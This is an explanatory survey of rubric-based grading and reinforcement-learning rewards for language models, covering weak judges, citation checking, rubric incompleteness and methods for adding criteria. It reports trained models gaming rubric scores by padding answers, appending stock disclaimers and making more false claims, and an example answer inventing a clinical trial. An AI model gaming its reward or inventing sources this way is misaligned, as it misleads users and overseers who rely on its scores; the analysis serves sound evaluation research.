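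Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose that moment without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when it couldn't see the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through, close to when the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

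Neither dropout nor early stopping checks whether a claim is true. An answer that cites an invented trial still earns points for any remaining criteria it matches.

### Catching unsupported claims

Writing the expected fact into the criterion, as in "Names paracetamol", helps with both problems. A criterion such as "Names a safer painkiller" leaves the judge to decide which painkillers are safer, and a weak judge might accept naproxen, which also raises the risk of bleeding. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) requires more generally that a judge be able to assess each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge.

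Rubric writers disagree about whether criteria should state the expected answer. The prompt that Shen and colleagues used to generate rubrics forbids criteria that answer the question directly, which is sensible when the model writing the rubric may have the answer wrong. The ivermectin rubric gave an incorrect expected value, 0.0%, and every answer that repeated the mistake earned credit. Having another model review the rubric may not catch its faults either. Aich and colleagues altered the criteria in 60 rubrics so that the judge had nothing firm to check against. When they gave these rubrics to Claude Opus 4.8, it identified the fault in none of them.

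Answer C would still meet a criterion that included the correct fact, because it states the right risk but supports it with an invented trial. Someone has to check the evidence separately to catch this. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did so for Chinese legal research reports on 72 topics, giving each report three scores from 0 to 1. Coverage measures whether the report discusses the required issues, support measures how much legal authority it cites for them, and trust measures whether the citations are reliable.

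To calculate trust, the judge scores each citation on whether the source exists ($E$), whether the report describes it faithfully ($F$) and whether it supports the claim in question ($A$). The three scores are multiplied and then averaged over the $n$ citations:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_iF_iA_i, \qquad \text{final score} = (\text{coverage} + \text{support}) \times \text{trust}$$

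Under this method, answer C would get credit for covering the bleeding risk, but its only citation has $E = 0$, so its trust score, and therefore its final score, would be zero.

The three scores often diverged:

| System | Coverage | Support | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Qwen_DR, a research agent | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Farui, a legal product | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

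Qwen_DR cited the most authority, so a rubric that rewarded a report only for citing authority would have ranked it first, even though it had the lowest trust score of the seven systems. Farui's citations were the most reliable, but it offered few of them and missed many of the issues. When Li and colleagues gave another Qwen system a case-law search as well as a statute search, its support score rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but its trust score fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

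Feedback on the citations helped. The system's trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 after it revised its reports using a list of the cited sources that didn't exist. The score reached 0.89 when the feedback also covered faithfulness and relevance. Support fell from 0.49 to 0.42, partly because the system removed unreliable citations. The scoring used the same three checks as the feedback, which probably exaggerates the gain, but removing invented sources is still an improvement.

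For this kind of checking, the judge needs access to the sources. If a real judgment is missing from the database, the judge may treat it as unverifiable and lower the trust score. A report with no citations gets a trust score of 1, so grading on trust alone would reward a writer for citing nothing. In medicine, the judge would need to look up trials and guidelines, which takes far more work than checking an answer against a list of criteria.

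## Why no rubric lists everything that matters

Answer C earned five points because the warfarin rubric had no criterion for whether the answer's Oslo trial was real. The rubric's author could add one, but the next answer might go wrong in a way the revised rubric doesn't cover. There are several arguments that no list can be complete, but some hold only for certain kinds of task, and the most general one proves less than it seems to.

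### Errors are harder to list than facts

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might be misleading, bloated, off-topic, overconfident or subtly false. An answer to the warfarin question needs only a few facts, but it could falsely claim that taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk, that skipping a warfarin tablet makes ibuprofen safe, or that internal bleeding always causes pain. The rubric's only absence criterion would miss all three errors because it covers only the claim that low doses are safe.

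A rubric author can cover every false claim with a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", but the judge then has to find the errors from its own knowledge, much as it would without a rubric. The broader a criterion of this kind is, the less guidance it gives the judge.

In some fields, errors are easier to list than merits. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) deals with virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. Many pictures could be equally good, so a rubric based on one reference picture tends to be either too generic or so specific that it penalises valid alternatives. The possible errors are more limited, so the paper's method counts detectable errors instead of checking for merits. According to the paper, the same probably holds for robot control and open-ended design.

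The argument is therefore strongest for long written answers to factual questions, because each extra sentence could contain a false claim that nobody anticipated.

### Good points that nobody foresaw

Suppose answer E warns about bleeding, names paracetamol and advises the patient to ask her prescriber. It also tells her to read the labels of cold and flu remedies, because some contain ibuprofen. This advice is useful because she might otherwise take the drug without knowing it, but no criterion mentions it, so answer E scores 10/12 with or without it. Replacing the advice with a list of warning signs would raise the score to 12/12.

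An answer that suggests exercises and a heat pack without mentioning paracetamol loses three points under the same rubric, although those alone might be enough for some patients with arthritis.

Experts with enough time can anticipate many things that users expect but don't ask for. Chen and colleagues describe ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, in which 39.4% of the criteria cover such unstated expectations. Its roughly 2,600 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of work, or more than an hour each. Because the work takes so long, most rubrics will leave some expectations out.

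Models can easily write many criteria, but somebody then has to choose among them. On legal tasks, *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) measures how much of an expert rubric a large pool of model-written criteria covers, and how much is still covered after a model picks a usable subset without seeing the expert rubric. It concludes that the bottleneck is ranking the criteria, not generating them. Many of the criteria in a longer list may also be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues found that 17.9% of model-written criteria got the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones.

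Even a rubric that names all the relevant qualities may not settle which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that define their criteria but give no rule for resolving conflicts between those criteria. If the warfarin rubric had no weights, it could not rank answer A, which lists warning signs, against answer E, which advises asking the prescriber, so a judge would have to decide which matters more.

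In the paper's tests, judges that don't reason before answering made up a majority rule for such conflicts, and even a frontier reasoning model didn't state the assumptions behind its trade-offs. Either kind of judge may happen to agree with a human grader, so high agreement doesn't show that the rubric was complete.

One cautious alternative is to name a winner only when one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. This leaves many pairs undecided. On HUMAINE, a set of human ratings, stating some of the trade-offs in advance raised the share of decided pairs by only 2.5 percentage points.

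### A proof that some quality always escapes

The most general argument is a mathematical proof in *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024). It shows that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some measure of quality that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. Someone predicting that quality from the criteria could do no better than guess its average every time.

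Suppose every criterion is yes-or-no, and let $Z$ be an answer's pattern, meaning the list of criteria it meets. With $n$ criteria there are at most $2^n$ patterns, or 32 for the warfarin rubric and 2,048 for a HealthBench conversation with the median 11 criteria. There are far more possible answers than patterns, so some different answers must share a pattern.

Let $S$ be any score that depends only on the pattern. It could be a weighted sum, an all-must-pass verdict or something more complicated. Now choose a quality function $Q$ that varies among answers with the same pattern but has the same mean, $\mu$, for every pattern. Averaging first within each pattern and then across patterns gives

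$$E[SQ] = E\big[S\,E[Q\mid Z]\big] = \mu\,E[S] = E[Q]\,E[S]$$

The covariance of $S$ and $Q$, $E[SQ] - E[S]E[Q]$, is therefore zero, and so is their correlation. One such $Q$ equals $\mu + 1$ for one answer, $\mu - 1$ for another equally common answer with the same pattern, and $\mu$ for every other answer.

Here is an example in which the missing quality is clarity, rated from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Rubric score | Clarity |
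|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as A, well organised | 0.83 | 7 |
| Same pattern as A, rambling | 0.83 | 3 |
| Same pattern as B, well organised | 0.25 | 7 |
| Same pattern as B, rambling | 0.25 | 3 |

Clarity averages 5 for both patterns, so the rubric score is no help in predicting it.

The original theorem needs a condition that its statement leaves out. Gupta and colleagues treat each criterion as a direction in a space and pick a new direction at right angles to all of them, which is possible only if the space has enough dimensions. If there were just two possible answers and one criterion told them apart, no quality function could vary independently of that criterion. Free text has enough variety to meet the condition, so the omission doesn't matter here.

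The more serious limit is that $Q$ may not describe anyone's judgment. For the correlation to be zero, answers that warn about bleeding must be no better on average than answers that don't. That could be true if $Q$ measured only clarity, but not if it measured a doctor's overall opinion. Gupta and colleagues say they don't mean the theorem to refute how fixed criteria perform in practice.

For a realistic quality function, the useful question is how much of it the patterns miss. Its variance splits into two parts:

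$$\text{Var}(Q) = \text{Var}\big(E[Q\mid Z]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Q\mid Z)\big]$$

A score based on the criteria can capture the first part, the variation between patterns, but not the second, the variation among answers with the same pattern. Suppose a doctor rates the four answers in the table 9, 7, 4 and 2 overall. The two patterns average 8 and 3, so the variance is 6.25 between patterns and 1 within them. The criteria can then account for 6.25/7.25, or 86%, of the variation in the doctor's ratings, even though the rubric is incomplete.

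The theorem shows that a bad case exists, but it doesn't establish how likely bad cases are. Chen and colleagues go beyond it when they write that, as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric matches the true measure of quality approaches zero, however carefully someone designs the rubric.

Gupta and colleagues suggest having a model write new criteria for each question, which improved results by 2.1% on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers. Different questions need different criteria, but the proof also applies to the answers to a single question once its rubric is fixed. The paper's claim that adaptive criteria avoid the problem is only an informal conjecture.

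### What a trained model does with the gaps

How much an omission matters also depends on how training changes the answers. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the model they had trained on medical questions under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The same three frontier models judged each pair twice, once with the question-specific rubrics and once without.

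The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. False credit from a weak judge can't explain this reversal, because the judges applying the rubrics were frontier models.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column of the table gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

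| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model clearly improved only on completeness. All three judges saw completeness rise and correctness, conciseness and relevance fall.

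A stronger training judge reduces the loss in overall quality. The medical answers' overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone, fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. On science questions, the drops were 0.31 and 1.65. Even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its original version.

A possible reason is that the rubrics mostly check whether an answer includes certain things and rarely whether it is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that check for the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, those that check for its absence carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Criteria requiring specific statements carried 49.4% of the weight, and those requiring the judge to check whether the answer was correct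 carried 3.6%.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet those criteria by ending every answer with the same advice to see a doctor. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers then compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not correlated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), which suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims, not from each claim becoming less reliable. Meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length.

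All of this evidence is correlational. Showing that the imbalance caused the decline would require retraining the model with different weights or added absence criteria and checking whether its answers stayed short and accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step.

The HealthBench results are also inconclusive. The researchers note that the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. But that balance can't be why the rubric-free judges found a smaller drop in quality, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. It is more likely that the questions differ, or that the trained model's answers to them were shorter, at 3,444 characters on average.

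The 78.4% majority may also be inflated. The "rubric-free" prompt defined the first five qualities in the table, so it worked much like a generic rubric. It also instructed the judges to score an answer with a long list and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it penalizes the kind of answer the trained model had learned to write. All the judges were models, and no doctor compared the answers, though the trained model scored higher than the original on HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

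*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found a reversal on physicians' criteria as well. A model trained on rubric scores gained 17.7 points for coverage but lost 8.2 on criteria that physicians had written, according to a judge in the same model family as the training judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another developer, as the judge, the gain was 5.5 points and the loss was 28.1. The reversal appeared with both judges, though its size differed greatly, and neither result depends on a prompt that asks for brevity.

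### Markers who know more than their criteria

Teachers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that fixed criteria often fail to capture the quality of essays, designs and other open-ended student work. Markers sometimes judge a piece brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them.

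Sometimes the marker can name a quality that turns out to be crucial but isn't on the list of criteria students received. Using it would break the agreement with the students, but ignoring it would produce a grade that the marker believes is wrong. According to Sadler, many markers quietly adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall impression. The completed rubric then seems to explain the grade, although the marker decided on the grade first.

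According to Sadler, published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Any usable rubric therefore includes only a small sample of the possible criteria. Sadler also says that some qualities are hard or impossible to put into words, even for markers who recognise them reliably.

Criteria can also interact. Advice to ask the prescriber is worth less in an answer that has already called low doses safe, but a weighted sum gives it two points either way. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and more than 40 larger combinations. Each added criterion creates more possible interactions, so a longer list doesn't necessarily bring the score closer to the marker's judgment of the whole answer.

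Sadler based these observations on conversations with academics and on earlier research, and he didn't measure how often such mismatches occur. He claims only that markers can take an unlisted quality into account when they grade holistically, but not when they stick to the list. He doesn't claim that overall impressions are reliable. Markers who grade holistically get tired, become stricter or more lenient over time, and give an average essay a lower mark after a run of excellent ones.

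An experiment by Yang and colleagues may be a recent example of rubrics leaving out something that matters. Lawyers in the experiment ranked answers better when they compared whole answers than when they used rubrics written with other qualities in mind.

People may not know their own criteria until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and looks for automatic checks that match the user's grades. The developers graded a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from tweets.

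Their criteria changed as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

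Adding a criterion for an unexpected error makes the rubric more complete, but relaxing "all" to "most" could either correct a rule that was too strict or just lower the standard to what the model can manage. One developer also admitted giving two bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study doesn't show whether the criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because sessions allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different outputs. The study had only nine volunteers and used mostly one task, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is.

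Choosing criteria after looking at outputs seems to help. In a separate test on 100 product descriptions, the researchers chose four criteria themselves, and the resulting checks caught 73% of the bad outputs. A fully automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed the same share of good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the researchers' three checks did as well as the automatic system's five. The researchers had also labelled the outputs, which probably gave their criteria an advantage.

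### When an incomplete rubric is good enough

One reply to these arguments is that a rubric doesn't have to list everything, only enough to serve its purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether a model warns patients about bleeding needs only one clear criterion, and that criterion can ignore style.

For some tasks, the criteria cover everything that matters, and Sadler excludes certain technical assignments from his criticism for this reason. If students must devise a method for solving a class of problems, for example, a marker can test whether it works, how long it takes and how well it handles difficult cases. Those three criteria are enough when nothing else about the method matters.

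Comparing models on open-ended questions is harder, but even there an incomplete rubric can rank them correctly. Let $r$ be the part of an answer's quality that the criteria capture and $u$ the part they miss. The difference in average quality between two models is

$$\bar{Q}_1 - \bar{Q}_2 = (\bar{r}_1 - \bar{r}_2) + (\bar{u}_1 - \bar{u}_2)$$

If both models are about equally clear, concise and accurate in the ways the rubric doesn't check, the second bracket is close to zero and the rubric ranks them correctly, though its scores for single answers may still be wrong. If the first model leads by 1 point on $r$, the ranking is right when that model trails by 0.3 on $u$ but wrong when it trails by 2. Adding more questions with the same kind of rubric won't correct a wrong ranking.

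Training on rubric scores is the most likely cause of such a gap, because it rewards anything that raises $r$ and doesn't penalize a drop in $u$. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, conciseness dropped by almost three points on a seven-point scale while the rubric score rose. A rubric that ranks models well when they haven't been trained on it may therefore be a poor training reward, so some developers add criteria during training.

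The reply also fails when nearly all the answers meet nearly all the criteria. The answers then differ very little in $r$, and the difference between a good answer and an excellent one lies mostly in $u$. A rubric can therefore stop being good enough because the models have improved.

To test whether a set of criteria is sufficient, Sadler proposes trying to find or write an outstanding answer that doesn't excel on all of them, and then an answer that does well on all of them but isn't good. If both attempts fail, the criteria are sufficient. Both succeed for the warfarin rubric. Answer E, with its advice about labels, could be the most useful reply and still not get full marks, and another answer could meet every presence criterion while citing the invented Oslo trial. An open criterion for other important points might give Answer E credit for its advice, but only a check of the sources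 would catch the invented trial.

Few rubrics would pass such a strict test, and a developer may only need to know how often the failures occur. To estimate this, experts can compare a sample of whole answers without the rubric and see how often they disagree with its scores. Where a real outcome exists, the developer can check the rubric against that instead. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric dimensions with a business's conversion rate, the share of contacts that lead to a sale or similar result. Some dimensions tracked it closely, while others had almost no relationship with it and only diluted the total score.

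## How new criteria are found when stronger models appear

The criteria in a rubric usually stop being useful one at a time. Once nearly every model names paracetamol as the alternative to ibuprofen, the criterion that checks for this is still correct but no longer helps a judge distinguish between answers. Someone then has to work out what distinguishes the better answers now. Researchers use models for much of this work. Models can easily propose criteria that separate answers, but they often can't determine whether the answers that meet those criteria are better.

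### How a rubric wears out

If a share $p$ of answers meets a criterion, the variance of its verdicts, counted as 1 for met and 0 for not met, is

$$\text{Var}(z) = p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is the share of answers that meet the criterion, the variance is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0475 when $p$ is 95%. The chance that two randomly chosen answers get different verdicts is $2p(1-p)$, so it falls from 50% to 9.5%.

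As a criterion goes from being met by half the answers to being met by nearly all of them, real differences between answers shrink, but the judge's error rate doesn't. If the judge gets a random 5% of its verdicts wrong, the errors add $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ to the variance of the verdicts and multiply the part that comes from real differences by $(1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$. When half the answers meet the criterion, real differences account for 0.2025 of a total variance of 0.25, or 81%. When 95% meet it, they account for 0.0385 of 0.086, or 45%, and the rest is noise from the judge's errors.

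Saturation, when most models meet most criteria, also weakens training. A common training method samples several answers to a question and rewards each one according to how its score compares with the group's average. A criterion that every answer meets raises all the scores equally, so the model learns nothing from it. If each of eight answers has an independent 95% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight meet it in $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of groups.

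A rubric can fail to separate models even when their average score is well below 100%. If every model meets the same six of ten equally weighted criteria and none meets the other four, they all score 60% and the rubric can't rank them. A developer therefore needs to look at how much results on each criterion vary between models, as well as at the total score.

HealthBench scores still separated the systems of 2025. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from −13.0% for a small open search model to 59.5% for GPT-5 with search, which was tested on only 100 of the questions. Current models may well do better, but their scores could also stop rising well below 100%, since doctors' own answers met only about a third of the criteria in ClinConsensus.

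### When answers go beyond the rubric's author

A rubric is saturated when answers meet the criteria its author wrote. A separate problem arises when an answer contains something useful that the author didn't know. Suppose a model warns the warfarin patient about an interaction, unknown to the author, with another of her medicines, and therefore advises against paracetamol. Its answer could be the best one and still lose three points for that advice. The rubric isn't saturated, and adding stricter criteria of the same kind would only make the grading less accurate.

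One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask experts to improve the models' answers. If other experts prefer the edited versions, the editors still know things that belong in the rubric. If not, new criteria may have to come from somewhere else, such as published sources, real outcomes or differences between the models' answers. Most recent methods start by comparing the models' answers.

### Comparing pairs of answers during training

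*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two answers to the question of how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and both answers mention this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider useful, and the other adds a needless detail about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so the rubric does not distinguish the useful addition from the needless one.

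Their method, OnlineRubrics, searches for such differences at every training step:

1. The model in training writes eight answers to a question, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It lists differences that the existing criteria miss and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. Each criterion must refer to something in one of the two answers.
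3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scores the answers against the old and new criteria together, and training uses these scores as the reward.

The list of new criteria starts empty at each step, so a criterion lasts only as long as the comparisons keep producing it.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general questions with human-written rubrics. The table compares several sources of reward. The first column shows scores on held-out human rubrics, and the others show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed opponent's.

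| Reward | Human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Model-written criteria | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written criteria | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human, plus pairs with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
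| Human, plus pairs with the previous version | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

On AlpacaEval, adding criteria drawn from pairs of answers raised the win rate by up to 8.6 points over human-written criteria alone. After adjustment for length, the gain was 2.4 to 3.5 points, so longer answers probably explain much of the raw improvement. Criteria from pairs clearly beat criteria from single answers in the head-to-head tests, but hardly at all on the human rubrics.

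A short proof in the paper supports adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would move the model under the true reward, and $g_R$ the direction under the current rubric. If $w_I$ contains the weights of the criteria that matter but are missing, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C\,\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where $C$ depends on the model and not on the rubric. Each missing criterion that someone adds lowers the bound. However, the proof assumes that the rubric contains only true criteria. If a spurious criterion with weight $v$ enters the rubric, the same argument gives a bound of $C(\lVert w_I \rVert_1 + |v|)$, so a wrong addition can undo the benefit of a right one.

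In the limewater example, one answer claims that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. This is false, because sulphur dioxide does too. A criterion that rewarded the claim would separate the two answers by giving extra credit to the one with the false statement.

### A stable core with changing additions

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, to search for sources and write long research reports. Each question's rubric has some criteria that stay fixed throughout training and others that change. GPT-4.1 writes the fixed criteria before training, using documents that a program finds by searching the web for each question.

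At each step, the model writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with the searches used to write them and the existing criteria, and proposes new criteria. Some reward a strength or a new fact in one of the reports. Others penalise bad practices, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

Shao and colleagues then keep only a limited number of the changing criteria. They drop any criterion on which all the reports score the same, rank the rest by the standard deviation of the reports' scores, and take those at the top. With eight reports and yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion that four reports meet (standard deviation 0.5) ranks above one that seven meet (0.33).

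This rule also drops criteria that no report meets yet, which may be the most demanding ones on the list. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a stored criterion out of the current score if it doesn't distinguish between the answers, but retires it as saturated only when every answer meets it.

Training on rubric scores raised DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The changing criteria account for only a small part of that gain. Without them, the average on three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, although the gap widened as training went on.

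Criteria also worked better when they were written from search results. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, these criteria raised an earlier version's average from 54.7 to 56.7, while criteria written without a search raised it to 55.6. On HealthBench, the criteria written without a search lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8, while those based on search results left it nearly unchanged at 37.9.

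A search can also reveal something missing from every answer, whereas a comparison only reveals qualities that at least one answer has. If none of the sampled answers tells the warfarin patient to check the labels of cold remedies, comparing them won't produce that criterion.

### Splitting broad criteria

Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the method behind Shen and colleagues' refined rubrics, repeatedly splits criteria that too many sample answers meet. In the warfarin rubric, "States the bleeding risk" might become one criterion about why combining the two drugs raises that risk and another about which symptoms need urgent care. The method also filters out criteria that overlap or favour a weak model's answers, and it stops once the filters have rejected a set number of proposed criteria (15 in the main experiments).

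Splitting makes a rubric longer, but criteria that tend to be met together add little. Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong answer of two. In the simplest case, all $m$ criteria are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

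Here $\mu$ measures how strongly one criterion's verdict points to the better answer, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors. The last fraction works like a count of independent criteria. If $\rho$ is 0, going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the count. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the count rises from 2.5 to 3.0, and it levels off at about 3.3 however many criteria are added.

The method therefore gives less weight to correlated criteria. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 73.3%. Weights chosen by a model reached 72.4%, a difference of only about three correct judgments across the 350 answer pairs.

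The choice of sample answers mattered much more. Accuracy fell to 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all the samples, instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each writing some, and to 60.3% when a small Llama model replaced Gemini. The method seems to depend on a second strong model whose answers differ from those of the model that writes the rubric. This is a problem for anyone extending a rubric for the strongest model available.

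### Learning from two excellent answers

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), which Shen and colleagues use as a baseline, repeatedly revises a rubric so that it separates pairs of high-quality answers. Excellent answers are useful because they probably all meet the obvious criteria, so whatever still separates them is likely to be missing from the rubric. Training also pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, which a saturated rubric can no longer rank.

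It is unclear whether the method in *Chasing the Tail* works better than splitting broad criteria. On JudgeBench, Shen and colleagues measured 67.6% for *Chasing the Tail* and 70.0% for their own splitting method with equal weights. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods with equal weights and rubrics written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over nine test sets, *Chasing the Tail* averaged 76.0% and the splitting method 71.6%, barely above the 71.1% for rubrics that the model wrote in one attempt. The two studies used different models and mostly different test sets, so both results could be right, but neither method is reliably better.

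### Criteria that separate answers for the wrong reason

All these methods favour criteria on which answers differ, but answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality. A criterion that rewards citing a clinical trial would score answer C, which cites an invented Oslo trial, above every honest answer that cites none. Scores on this criterion could vary as much as scores on a sound one.

Guan and colleagues measured how often such criteria survive review. In their method, one model writes both the answers and the new criteria, and is rewarded for criteria that distinguish between the answers. A frozen copy of the original model checks each criterion for factual errors, unsupported demands and duplication. The researchers trained one version with this check and one without, then had three annotators with experience of medical rubrics review the stored criteria for 20 questions.

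| Fault found by the annotators | With the check (157 criteria) | Without the check (192 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the facts | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Repeats another criterion | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| Makes unsupported demands about style | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Makes unsupported demands about length | 0% | 5.2% |
| Any fault, including rarer ones | 5.1% | 39.1% |

The bad criteria also lowered the trained model's scores. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, the model scored 49.3 before training, 47.8 after training without the check, and 53.8 after training with it. The difference on HealthBench was smaller, with 43.1 without the check and 45.1 with it.

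Updating a rubric helps little if the model that writes the new criteria is weak. On HealthBench, a fixed model-written rubric led to a score of 38.9. The score was 39.5 when an untrained model with 8 billion parameters kept adding criteria, and 42.3 when GPT-4.1 added them.

Some methods try to keep only the useful differences by assuming in advance which answer is better. Shen and colleagues filter criteria on the assumption that GPT-4o's answers are better than those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is usually true but not on every point. Suppose the stronger model gives the warfarin patient a long, confident explanation and the weaker one tells her to check with a pharmacist before taking anything new. The filter would discard a criterion rewarding that advice, even though the NHS gives it too.

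The filter is circular if the rubric is meant to rank models. Suppose two models are graded on 20 criteria about matters of taste, and each meets a different 10. The score is 10 to 10. If the filter removes the criteria that only the supposedly weaker model meets, the other model wins 10 to 0. Shen and colleagues accept that their filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend turning it off in those cases or checking the criteria against several strong models.

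Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, make a similar assumption about time. Their model learns to write rubrics that help a small judge score its current answers above its earlier ones. The reward for a rubric depends mainly on the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{margin} = J(q, r, a_{\text{later}}) - J(q, r, a_{\text{earlier}})$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score for an answer $a$ to question $q$ under rubric $r$. The method needs no human labels, but it works only if training improves the answers. If training made them worse, as judges without a rubric found in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a rubric writer would be rewarded for criteria that favour the worse answers, and the next round of training would reinforce them.

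The criteria in EvoLM also became more concrete. The share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that were only labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. For a problem about the largest area possible with a perimeter of 48, the rubric put 80% of its weight on a criterion that gave the answer, 144. A judge with only 1.7 billion parameters can easily check an answer against that criterion.

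The rubric then becomes a reference answer written by the model being trained. This helps if the model has solved the problem, but if it hasn't, the rubric will reward its mistake, as happened with the ivermectin rubric, whose expected answer was 0.0%.

The resulting criteria matched experts' standards only loosely. Li and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by expert-written rubrics and checked whether EvoLM's rubrics gave the same order. The two orders matched for 58.4% of HealthBench pairs and 59.3% of pairs from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Guessing would match about 50%, and GPT-4.1's rubrics matched 52.5% and 51.0%, respectively. The judge model was small, and some pairs were nearly tied. Leaving out the closest pairs raised EvoLM's agreement to 68.7% on ResearchQA but only to 59.0% on HealthBench.

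### Testing a criterion before adding it

Reading a criterion is a poor way to tell whether it helps. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models to pick the better version of each rubric. When the models read only the rubrics, they chose correctly 15% to 40% of the time in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and 72% of the time in the sixth. When they compared answers written to satisfy each version, they chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time.

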